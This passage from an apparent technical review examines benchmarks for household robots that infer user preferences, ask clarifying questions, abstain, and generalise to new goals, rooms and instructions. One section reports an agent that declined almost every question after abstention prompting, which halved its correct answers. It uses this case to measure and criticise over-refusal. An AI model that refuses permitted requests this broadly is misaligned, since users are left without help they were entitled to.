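| Choices, with demonstrations | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Choices, without | 82.0% | 31.9% |
| Order of steps, with demonstrations | 78.0% | 52.1% |
| Order of steps, without | 18.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the choices without any information about the person. For most of these items, therefore, common sense and the person's habit give the same answer, as with the rice in the pantry. The items about the order of tasks are a much better test of inference, because general knowledge is rarely enough to predict whether someone tidies before or after eating.

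Xu and colleagues also counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's plan into a reference plan. For choices, where the reference plans average 15.8 steps, GPT-5.5 was off by 6.1 steps when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference, and 0.1 when the researchers supplied the preference. This supports their conclusion that inferring preferences is the main difficulty. For order, however, the error was still 9.8 steps with the preference supplied, down from 21.9, so planning was also hard.

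Writing the preference down helped partly because the prompt indicated that there was one to find. The prompt for direct planning did not mention preferences, and a version that did performed substantially better. Scoring against a single reference plan may also penalise plans that the person would have liked equally well, although the order of interchangeable objects does not affect the score.

### Asking the user

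Neither benchmark lets an agent express doubt. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a system that can ask the user yes-or-no questions before it puts groceries in a fridge. It works as follows:

1. A language model looks at two demonstrations and writes five candidate preferences that fit both. Each starts with a probability of 20%.
2. The system makes a plan for each candidate and checks what share of the placements in each plan would satisfy each of the five.
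3. It looks for a plan that is good enough under all the candidates. A plan's shortfall under a candidate is the difference between its score and the best available plan's. If the average shortfall, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, is 0.07 or less, the system stops and uses that plan.
4. Otherwise, it picks a question from a prepared list of 20. It chooses the one with the largest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
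5. It updates the probabilities after the answer and returns to step 3.

If Ana's and Ben's rules are equally likely, asking about the peanut butter would provide no information about which one applies, while asking about the bread would provide about half of the one bit needed to settle it. If all six items need a place, Ana's arrangement has a shortfall of 2/6 under Ben's rule, which averages to 0.17 across the two rules, so the system asks. If the answer moves the odds to 90:10, the average shortfall drops to 0.03 and the system stops asking.

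Under the stopping rule, the system can fail to ask about a few uncertain items in a large batch. If the two rules were equally likely and disagreed about only two of twenty groceries, the average shortfall would be 0.05. The system would then guess where to put those two items instead of asking. A designer could avoid this by applying the limit to each item.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 generated cases, with a language model simulating the user. The preferences ranged from fixed places to exceptions and conditions. A case counted as correct if the system's plan fully satisfied the true preference.

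| Method | Correct | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35% | 0 |
| A language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
| A language model questions the user about the same candidates | 43% | about 4 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

Choosing questions by information gain was clearly better than letting the language model choose, at least with the 2024 models. In 11 of the 42 failed cases, the true preference was not among the five candidates, so asking questions could not have identified it. In nine others, the simulated user answered incorrectly, which is a fault in the test rather than the system. A designer should therefore check a simulated user separately before relying on its answers. Wrong answers also explain why asking more questions sometimes lowered accuracy on the more complex preferences.

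In nine scenarios with objects in a real fridge, the system failed to find the preference at least three times. It had asked five questions in one of these cases and none in two others, so it can also be wrong without detecting any uncertainty. Preparing the candidates and questions took almost ten minutes per task, longer than many people would take to put the groceries away themselves.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a different rule for when to ask. The robot lists several possible next steps, and a language model gives its confidence in each. The researchers first use 400 scenarios with known answers to find a confidence cut-off that the right option clears as often as the user requires. In a new scenario, the robot discards every option below the cut-off. It acts if exactly one option is left and asks for help otherwise. For example, if there are two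 bowls on the counter, the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" may leave two options.

This method statistically guarantees a success rate, and it needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives Ren and colleagues tried. But the guarantee holds only if people answer correctly and new scenarios resemble the 400 used to set the cut-off. Scenarios from a household with unusual habits may not resemble them.

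### Leaving an object out

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* introduces APOR, a benchmark in which the correct answer for an object can be "unplaced", meaning that it belongs nowhere in the room. The researchers used a language model to simulate 30 users with ten styles of organising, such as keeping everything within low reach, and to arrange objects in 150 rooms. "Unplaced" is the correct answer for 17% of the objects, but the researchers partly set this rate by removing some of the objects that the model had left out. They also warn that the data are no substitute for real people's preferences.

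In APOR, "unplaced" means that the user would not want the object there, not that the robot is unsure. If Ana wouldn't keep a hammer in her pantry, a robot that leaves it out gets credit whether it understood this or just didn't know where to put the hammer.

The paper's system, APOLLO, starts with a small model trained only on one user's five earlier arrangements of one room. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every surface and to "unplaced". If the two highest probabilities differ by less than a threshold, APOLLO passes the object to a language model, which uses the prompts of ContextSortLM, the best-performing method in the original PARSEC results. Suppose the small model gives Ana's sauce 0.48 for the lower shelf, 0.40 for the upper and 0.12 for unplaced. The gap is 0.08, so APOLLO would pass the sauce to the language model at the threshold used on PARSEC (0.15) but not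 at the one used on APOR (0.05).

On PARSEC, where every object has a place, APOLLO's accuracy was 0.61. The small model alone had no general knowledge of household objects, but it reached 0.59, the same as ContextSortLM. Five earlier arrangements evidently contain a lot of information if a model uses them fully. APOLLO sent 23% of the objects to the language model. Its 0.02 gain over the small model may partly reflect how the researchers chose the threshold, by comparing results on saved predictions.

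On APOR, the separate scores are more informative than the combined one:

| | All objects | Objects that have a place | Objects to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The small model had the worst placement score but nearly the best overall score, because it was good at recognizing which objects to leave unplaced. Averaged over the ten styles, about 30% of the test objects should be left unplaced. A robot that placed nothing would therefore score roughly 0.30 on all objects, probably more than ContextSortLM. Calling the language model for 57% of objects improved APOLLO's placements but worsened its decisions about what to leave unplaced, so the combined score hardly changed.

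The researchers estimate that APOLLO takes 1.1 seconds per case on PARSEC and 11.6 on APOR, compared with 4.9 and 20.3 for ContextSortLM. These estimates assume that sending a quarter of the objects to the language model takes a quarter as long as sending all of them. But 62% of the PARSEC scenes needed at least one call. If a call for one object takes nearly as long as a call for the whole scene, APOLLO would take about 3 seconds per case on PARSEC.

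Passing an object the robot is unsure about to a language model takes no effort from Ana, but the model has no information about her beyond the examples. If the examples leave her rule and Ben's equally likely, the model's choice can only be based on what people usually do. Asking Ana would provide the missing information.

### Scoring questions and refusals

A robot that never acts makes no wrong placements, and one that asks about every jar can get them all right. Suppose a test has 100 items. The examples settle the answer for 50 of them and leave two equally likely places for the other 50. A right placement earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 2 because Ana has to hunt for the jar, and a question costs 0.4. If a robot that understands the examples always gets the settled items right, and Ana always answers correctly, four ways of behaving would score as follows:

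| Robot | Right | Wrong | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always acts | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Asks only when the examples leave doubt | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

The first robot would tie with the last two on errors alone, and the last two would tie with each other on correct placements alone.

Under this scoring, a robot that acts with probability p of being right earns 3p − 2 points on average, while asking earns 0.6. The robot should act only if it is more than 87% sure. After seeing Ana's bread, it is 82% sure where the sauce goes, so it should ask. If the penalty for asking were 0.6 points, the threshold would be 80% and the robot should put the jar away without asking. The ranking of two robots can depend on these point values, so a benchmark should also publish the counts behind the score.

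Rewarding a system for recognising doubt without checking its other answers can make the system much worse. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paired 1,636 answerable questions about homes with 1,636 that an agent should decline, such as what is on "the white cabinet" in a room with several. The best model they tested declined 43% of the questions it should have, compared with 91% for people. Detailed instructions about when to decline raised one system's rate on these questions from 27% to 99.5%. Its F1 score for declining rose from 37% to 66%, slightly below the 67% that a program would get by declining everything, and its rate of correct answers fell from 52% to 24%.

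A model trained on questions about images learned to decline most of the ones it should, but it did almost as well without the images, so it was mainly reacting to the wording. A pantry benchmark can prevent this by pairing the same request, "put away the pasta sauce", with examples that show where the sauce goes in one case and leave it unclear in another.

Some benchmarks for text-based agents already pair ambiguous items with clear ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details such as colour from some shopping instructions and scores whether the agent asks for clarification only when something is missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports how often a model asks about ambiguous items and how often it asks about clear ones, which shows whether it simply asks about everything. The robot benchmark LIBERO-PeRM includes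 conflicting preferences but doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks about it.

Estimates of how much a question burdens users should come from users themselves, as the number of questions is only a rough guide. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a robot about their belongings. They rated the burden of interruption at 3.20 on average when the robot asked questions during the task, 2.28 when it asked afterwards, and 2.52 when they led the teaching themselves. They worried less about having left something out when the robot asked, whether during the task or afterwards, than when they led. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, measures the time and mental effort each method requires. One of its methods required 153 comparisons between pairs of robot settings, which would be a lot of work even if each comparison were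 easy.

A test that ends after one jar also overstates the burden of asking a question. Once Ana has explained that sauce goes with pasta, the robot can use her answer every week, so a designer should average that burden over several shopping trips.

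## Testing whether an agent follows changed goals and new preferences

A robot that has put Ana's groceries away correctly for a month may have learned how she sorts food, or it may have memorised a place for each jar. Nobody can tell which until she buys something new, moves house or asks for a different arrangement. In a held-out test, the designer makes such a change deliberately by testing the robot on something left out of its training data.

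### What to keep out of training

| New in the test | In the pantry | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | The jam starts at the other end of the worktop | The robot locates the jam instead of repeating a movement |
| Objects | The jam comes in a square jar | It can recognise and handle unfamiliar things |
| Rooms | The pantry is in another home | Its skills don't depend on one home |
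| Tasks | It has to unload a dishwasher after practising only with groceries | It can apply its skills to a new chore |
| Goals | The usual six items, but with the jam on the lower shelf | It acts on the goal it receives |
| People | The owner's habits are absent from the training data | It can serve a stranger |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, BEHAVIOR's hidden scenes use unseen starting positions but keep the tasks and goals that the teams trained on.

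Batra and colleagues distinguish weak generalisation, where the test stays close to the training conditions, from strong generalisation, where the agent meets things it has never encountered. The distinction covers new physical surroundings but not new people, which is reasonable when the target is fixed. But a robot could handle unfamiliar kitchens and jars and still put one person's bread where another person would want it. PARSEC is unusual in testing agents with both new users and new environments.

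Testing each change separately is not enough either. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed simulated tabletop tasks in one way at a time and then in two ways at once. If one change cut a robot's success rate from 100% to 80%, and another on its own cut it to 70%, the two together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. Pairs of changes consistently lowered the success rate of a model called OpenVLA-OFT by more than this calculation predicts. All of these changes were physical, but a robot that copes with a new kitchen and a new person separately could plausibly also fail when it meets both together.

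### High scores without reading the instruction

LIBERO, the benchmark that Fei and colleagues modified, uses the same tasks for training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little to notice. Many models now succeed more than 90% of the time, including fifteen in Fan and colleagues' safety tests.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. It altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved them, reworded the instruction, changed the task, or changed the background. Three models that did well on the original benchmark almost always failed when the objects were moved or the task was changed, with some scores falling to 0.0%. One exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after the objects were moved. Changes in colour or wording lowered scores much less.

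Some of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that rewording an instruction may have little effect because the robot is repeating learned movements rather than following the instruction. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements. When they took the bottle away, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. These individual examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

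Fei and colleagues tested it more systematically. For each of ten models, they measured the effect of seven kinds of change. Here are the success rates of three models for five of them:

| | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
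| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell fairly little when the instruction changed, so Fei and colleagues tested it with no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks, where the robot picks out one of several groceries. The scene alone must have been enough to identify the task.

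The researchers then asked for a different object on the same table, the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object. Rewording the instruction cannot expose this problem because the correct action stays the same, so the test designer has to change the goal while keeping the scene the same.

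A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by responding only to sentences it has seen before. Suppose three robots have perfect motor skills and have practised with one instruction per scene:

| | Original instruction | Same goal, new words | New goal, familiar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the scene | passes | passes | fails |
| Recognises only exact sentences | passes | fails | passes |
| Understands the instruction | passes | passes | passes |

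The original test cannot tell any of the robots apart. Each of the other two tests fails to detect one of the faulty robots, so a benchmark needs both of those tests.

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the second fault. They used LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that all begin in the same scene, so the instruction is the only way to tell which task to do. They kept the scene unchanged and wrote 4,092 new versions of the instructions. For example, "Turn on the stove" became "Turn on the cooktop" or "I need the stove turned on".

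All seven model configurations scored lower than on the original benchmark, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and VLA-Adapter score almost the same on the original (98.8% and 98.2%) but fell to 76.0% and 46.3%. Changing the names of objects in the instructions lowered scores more than changing the verbs. In 80–96% of failures, the robot's path diverged from the correct one, which suggests that it had misidentified the task rather than carried it out badly.

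These results also limit how far one can generalise from the salad dressing example. A model that ignored the instruction could complete only about one in ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, so one that scores 98% can at least distinguish ten familiar sentences. It may be using them merely as labels, like the task codes that Larchenko and colleagues' BEHAVIOR policy receives. The same reasoning applies to the blank-instruction test, where Fei and colleagues report a marked fall in performance only on LIBERO's long tasks. Without an instruction, no model could know which LIBERO-Goal task to do, so their finding makes sense only where a model can infer the task from the scene.

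Some of the new wordings are ambiguous. "The stove is still off" could be a request to turn it on or just a remark, so a robot that does nothing may still have understood the words. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of the 4,092 versions change both the action and the object, 870 change only the action and 259 change only the object. The overall score therefore mostly reflects versions that change both, and a designer who wants to know whether "cooktop" causes trouble needs the separate results for each type of change.

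Kim and colleagues also give more credit for understanding distant rewordings. They measure how well the new sentence preserves the key words (K) and the grammatical structure (S), each with a maximum of 1, and define its distance from the original as

distance = 1 − (K + S) / 2

Each success then counts in proportion to this distance. VLA-Adapter's score drops by a further 22%, from 46.3 to 36.1, so it evidently succeeded mainly on the easier versions. The score for π0.5 drops by only 8%.

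The re-binding paper also uses a test that covers both faults. It takes ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with ten starting states each and pairs every starting view with three instructions: the original, a rewording, and the instruction for a different task. The test takes little effort to run because it has so few tasks. Since the starting view is the same for all three instructions, any difference in what the robot tries to do must come from the wording or from chance.

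### How much the models have improved

Models have become much more robust since 2025. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2% when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, where no model in the original comparison had exceeded about 50%. Moved cameras and large layout changes remain difficult.

Training on varied data is a good way to make a robot more reliable, but it helps with some changes more than others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included the kinds of changes they test, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed arm pose. Such training also changes what the test measures. If a robot has trained with many camera positions, its success with a new position shows that it can handle more changes of that kind, but not kinds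 of change it hasn't trained on. Leaderboards should therefore list each model's training data.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026), models scored between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para without having trained on its rewordings. The model with the highest LIBERO-Plus average, 85.3%, ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para. An average over many kinds of change can hide such differences. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) instead reports a separate LIBERO-PRO score for each kind of change and each group of tasks. Each score comes from 200 attempts, so chance could shift it by up to 7 points either way.

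### Adding a preference to a familiar task

LIBERO-PeRM, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that scores task success and preference satisfaction separately, changes what the user wants while leaving the nominal task alone. It has 37 individual preferences of three kinds:

- Eight motion preferences limit how the robot moves, such as faster, higher or away from the stove.
- Fourteen skill preferences concern one action, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it.
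- Fifteen user profiles affect which object or place the robot chooses, such as red objects, dairy products, or the upper drawer for food.

Combining these with different scenes and instructions gives 312 tasks, some of which have no preference. Software generated the 40,800 demonstrations, and people reviewed samples of them. In a survey, 15 people rated the preferences an average of 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility in a real home, though some are odd, such as throwing an object instead of placing it.

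Each attempt receives a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. The label counts only if the task succeeds:

satisfaction = average of (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) × label

This prevents a robot from earning credit for holding a mug by the handle and then dropping it. It also means that low satisfaction can result from either ignoring the preference or failing at the task.

Li and colleagues first tested six models without any training on preferences. Here are four of them, with task success followed by satisfaction:

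| | No preference | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 97.5% / 24.4% | 100% / 25.0% | 19.1% / 19.1% |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 80.0% / 27.6% | 73.1% / 18.3% | 17.7% / 17.7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 90.0% / 20.7% | 76.9% / 11.5% | 9.8% / 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 70.0% / 7.3% | 64.1% / 3.2% | 3.9% / 3.9% |

π0.5 completed nearly all the motion and skill tasks, but its satisfaction was a quarter of its success rate in both columns. It would be natural to conclude that it followed the preference a quarter of the time. More likely, every successful attempt got the label 1/4, since a mixture of full marks and zeros would be unlikely to give exactly a quarter twice.

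The paper's appendix does not define what earns a 1/4. Finishing the task cannot earn it automatically, because OpenVLA-OFT's satisfaction was only about a tenth of its success rate on motion and a twentieth on skills, so many of its successful attempts must have scored 0. Perhaps π0.5's usual way of moving already comes a little closer to some preferences. Li and colleagues could check this by running π0.5 without the preference sentence and scoring it against the same preference. If it still got 25%, the sentence had made no difference.

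In the last column, each model's success and satisfaction scores are identical, which suggests that the success condition already required the preferred object. If so, a robot that picked up the green mug for someone who prefers red would fail the task as well as go against the preference. The benchmark then doesn't really separate success from satisfaction for user profiles, at least in this test.

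### After training on preferences

Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 on demonstrations of all three kinds of preference. They tested it in familiar layouts and in new ones, with the same tasks and preferences:

| | Task success | Satisfaction | Satisfaction divided by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% | 97% |
| New layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% | 76% |

The fall in preference satisfaction from 82.5% to 28.4% comes mostly from failing at the task, rather than from failing to carry preferences over to a new room. If satisfaction had stayed at 97% of the task success rate, it would have been about 36% in the new layouts. Lower task success therefore accounts for roughly 46 of the 54 percentage points, and the other eight come from satisfying preferences less well in the attempts that succeeded.

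The effect also depended on the kind of preference. In new layouts, the preference satisfaction rate was still 94% of the task success rate for skill preferences, but only 61% for user profiles. A robot that has learned to grasp a mug by its handle can often still do so when the mug is somewhere new, if it completes the task. Choosing the right object seems to depend more on where that object was during training.

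Training on five layouts gave better results than training on two with the same total number of demonstrations. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because they helped the model distinguish the movements required by the task from those that reflect the preference. A new layout combined with a different task remained much harder, even when the preference was familiar.

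Li and colleagues also compared two ways of training π0.5 on both preferences and ordinary LIBERO tasks. When they trained it on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed only 52.3% of the tasks that had no preference. When they trained it on both together, it completed 91.0% of those tasks and reached 84.5% satisfaction on tasks with preferences. On motion preferences, however, it reached only 66.1%, compared with 85.4% for the model trained only on preferences.

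The mixed training also helped in the part of the benchmark where the instruction implies a preference without naming it. Given "The mug just came out of the microwave", for example, the robot should infer that it ought to use the handle. It can infer this from common sense about hot mugs, without knowing anything about the mug's owner. Satisfaction was 70.1% after mixed training and 42.6% after training on preferences alone.

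### Combining, separating and opposing preferences

Ana might want the robot to work quickly and to pick up mugs by the handle. LIBERO-PeRM tests whether a robot that has learned two such preferences separately can follow both at once, and whether one that has learned them together can follow just one.

In the combination test, π0.5 trained on preferences A and B separately and then received both. It completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 58.3% in conditions it had trained on. In the separation test, it trained on A and B together and on A alone, and then had to follow B alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks but satisfied the preference in none of them. Training on "quickly, by the handle" and "quickly" was not enough for it to follow "by the handle" alone. The combination results suggest that the model could reuse some of what it had learned,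 but it apparently had not learned B separately from the pair.

Some preferences, such as speeding up and slowing down, cannot both be satisfied. When preferences conflict, Li and colleagues count the one that the robot satisfied better. Even under this lenient rule, satisfaction fell from 63.4% in familiar conditions to 47.8% with conflicting preferences, neither of which clearly dominated. Task success fell from 73.0% to 66.0%.

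In another test, the preference conflicted with the task. The robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 attempts, in which case the first two would differ by one attempt. The third is more informative because it shows that the robot often accomplished nothing useful when the task and preference conflicted.

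### What counts as a new preference

In LIBERO-PeRM, the model learns what "pick by the handle" looks like from demonstrations, but the user still states the preference in words during the test. In Ana's pantry, the robot has to infer her preference from how she arranged things earlier. LIBERO-PeRM does not test this kind of inference, as its paper states.

It also doesn't hold out people for testing. Each of its "users" is a single sentence, and the tests after training mostly reuse preferences from the training data in a new layout or task. The combinations come closest to new preferences, but their parts appeared in training. All the preferences were new only in the first test, where the models had no training on preferences.

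A designer could keep some preferences out of training entirely. The robot might train on pointing handles outward and on several other ways of placing things, and then receive "point the handle towards the wall" for the first time during testing. To test whether the robot responds to the sentence, the designer should run every scene twice with opposite preferences and count a pair as a success only if both attempts are right. A robot that always points the handle outward would satisfy half of the individual requests but none of the pairs. The tasks with conflicting preferences already pair the same scene and task with two opposing preferences, so they would suit this test.

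To test whether the robot uses a person's history, the designer would replace the two sentences with examples of how Ana and Ben had previously arranged their pantries, then have the robot put away the same jar for each of them. To test the robot on new people, the designer would have to keep Ana's and Ben's arrangements out of the training data but could include other people's.

### Finding Lily's backpack

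*PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the goal depends on who owns an object. A simulated robot reads a description of a home (for example, that the red-brown couch in the living room belongs to Zuri) and then gets a request such as "Navigate to Zuri's couch". The benchmark has more than 2,000 episodes in over 30 realistic homes. In easy episodes, each person owns one object. In medium episodes, people may own several, and in hard episodes they may also share them.

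In the navigation task, the robot has 500 steps to reach the object in an unfamiliar home and must stop within a metre of it. In the other task, it first explores the home for up to 2,500 steps and then has to mark the object's position on its map. People did much better at both:

| | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, all episodes | 63.5% | 28.9% |
| Marking the position, easy | 95.3% | 25.3% |
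| Marking the position, hard | 83.4% | 15.2% |

(The paper also gives the best agent an overall score of 16.8% for marking positions, but its scores for the three levels imply about 21%.)

Difficulties other than personalisation also contribute to this gap. The description states who owns what, and in the navigation task a language model picks out the relevant object from it. The robot then has to find a "green jacket in the closet" in an unfamiliar home, which would be hard whoever owned the jacket. In the marking task, the language model only lists what each person owns. The software finds likely places for all of these objects on the map, then chooses the one that best matches the request, so it could confuse two people's couches. Ziliotto and colleagues partly blame the object-recognition software. The comparison in the marking task is also uneven, because people could rotate and zoom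 a three-dimensional model of the home while the agent used a coarse flat map.

A simple control would separate the difficulty of finding an object from the difficulty of knowing whose it is. The same robot could search for the same object with the request "Navigate to the red-brown couch in the living room", which doesn't mention an owner. If it did just as badly, ownership would not be the problem. Knowing the home made a large difference for people. Those who saw a map beforehand succeeded in 86% of the navigation episodes.

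PersONAL tests whether a robot can change its goal when the owner's name changes, which matters in a shared household. But the description fixes the target once the robot has read it. Ownership changes between episodes and doesn't reflect anyone's habits, so the robot cannot infer it by watching how people live. A robot with a perfect score could fetch Ana's mug without knowing where she would like it put afterwards.

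### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Most tests so far took place in simulators. In September 2026, the robotics company Figure tested its humanoid in 30 real homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had collected no data in these homes and made no adjustments for individual homes. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

Figure set the scoring rules in advance, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes them in detail:

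- In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy.
- It had three minutes to fold each towel, with the four corners within an inch of one another.
- On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the duvet smooth. The robot had one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

Attempts earned no partial credit, and an attempt failed if anyone had to intervene for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. This measure is demanding, because a robot that put away each toy with 96% reliability would clear a room of 14 toys only about 56% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

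Figure also tested a model with the same design and task-specific training but no pretraining on Index, the company's large collection of data on human behaviour. It succeeded in 9% of attempts. With 420 attempts, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so the pretraining evidently helped the robot work in new homes. But the attempts took place in only 30 homes, with an average of 14 in each, so the 56% is less precise than it would be if all 420 attempts were independent.

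The test used new homes and objects. An AI model checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the task-specific training data, and people then confirmed this. The robot also had to use whatever beds and sofas it found. Figure had already trained the robot on all three tasks in other places. Index also contains some examples of them, although 凤凰网 reports that each task makes up at most 1.9% of the data.

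The goals did not vary from home to home. Figure used a separately trained version of the model for each chore, so the choice of version may already have determined what the robot would do. The results are therefore good evidence that the robot can apply a practised skill in an unfamiliar house, but they give little evidence about whether it would respond to a different goal. To test that, researchers could give the towel-folding robot the same towel twice and tell it to fold the towel in half the first time and roll it up the second.

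The new homes also did not test the robot on new preferences. Figure rented the houses, according to posts by its chief executive, Adcock (2026), and used the same scoring rules in all of them. To test preferences, the company would need homes with residents. It could show the robot a few towels that each household had already folded, then ask the residents whether they would put away the robot's towels as they are or refold them.
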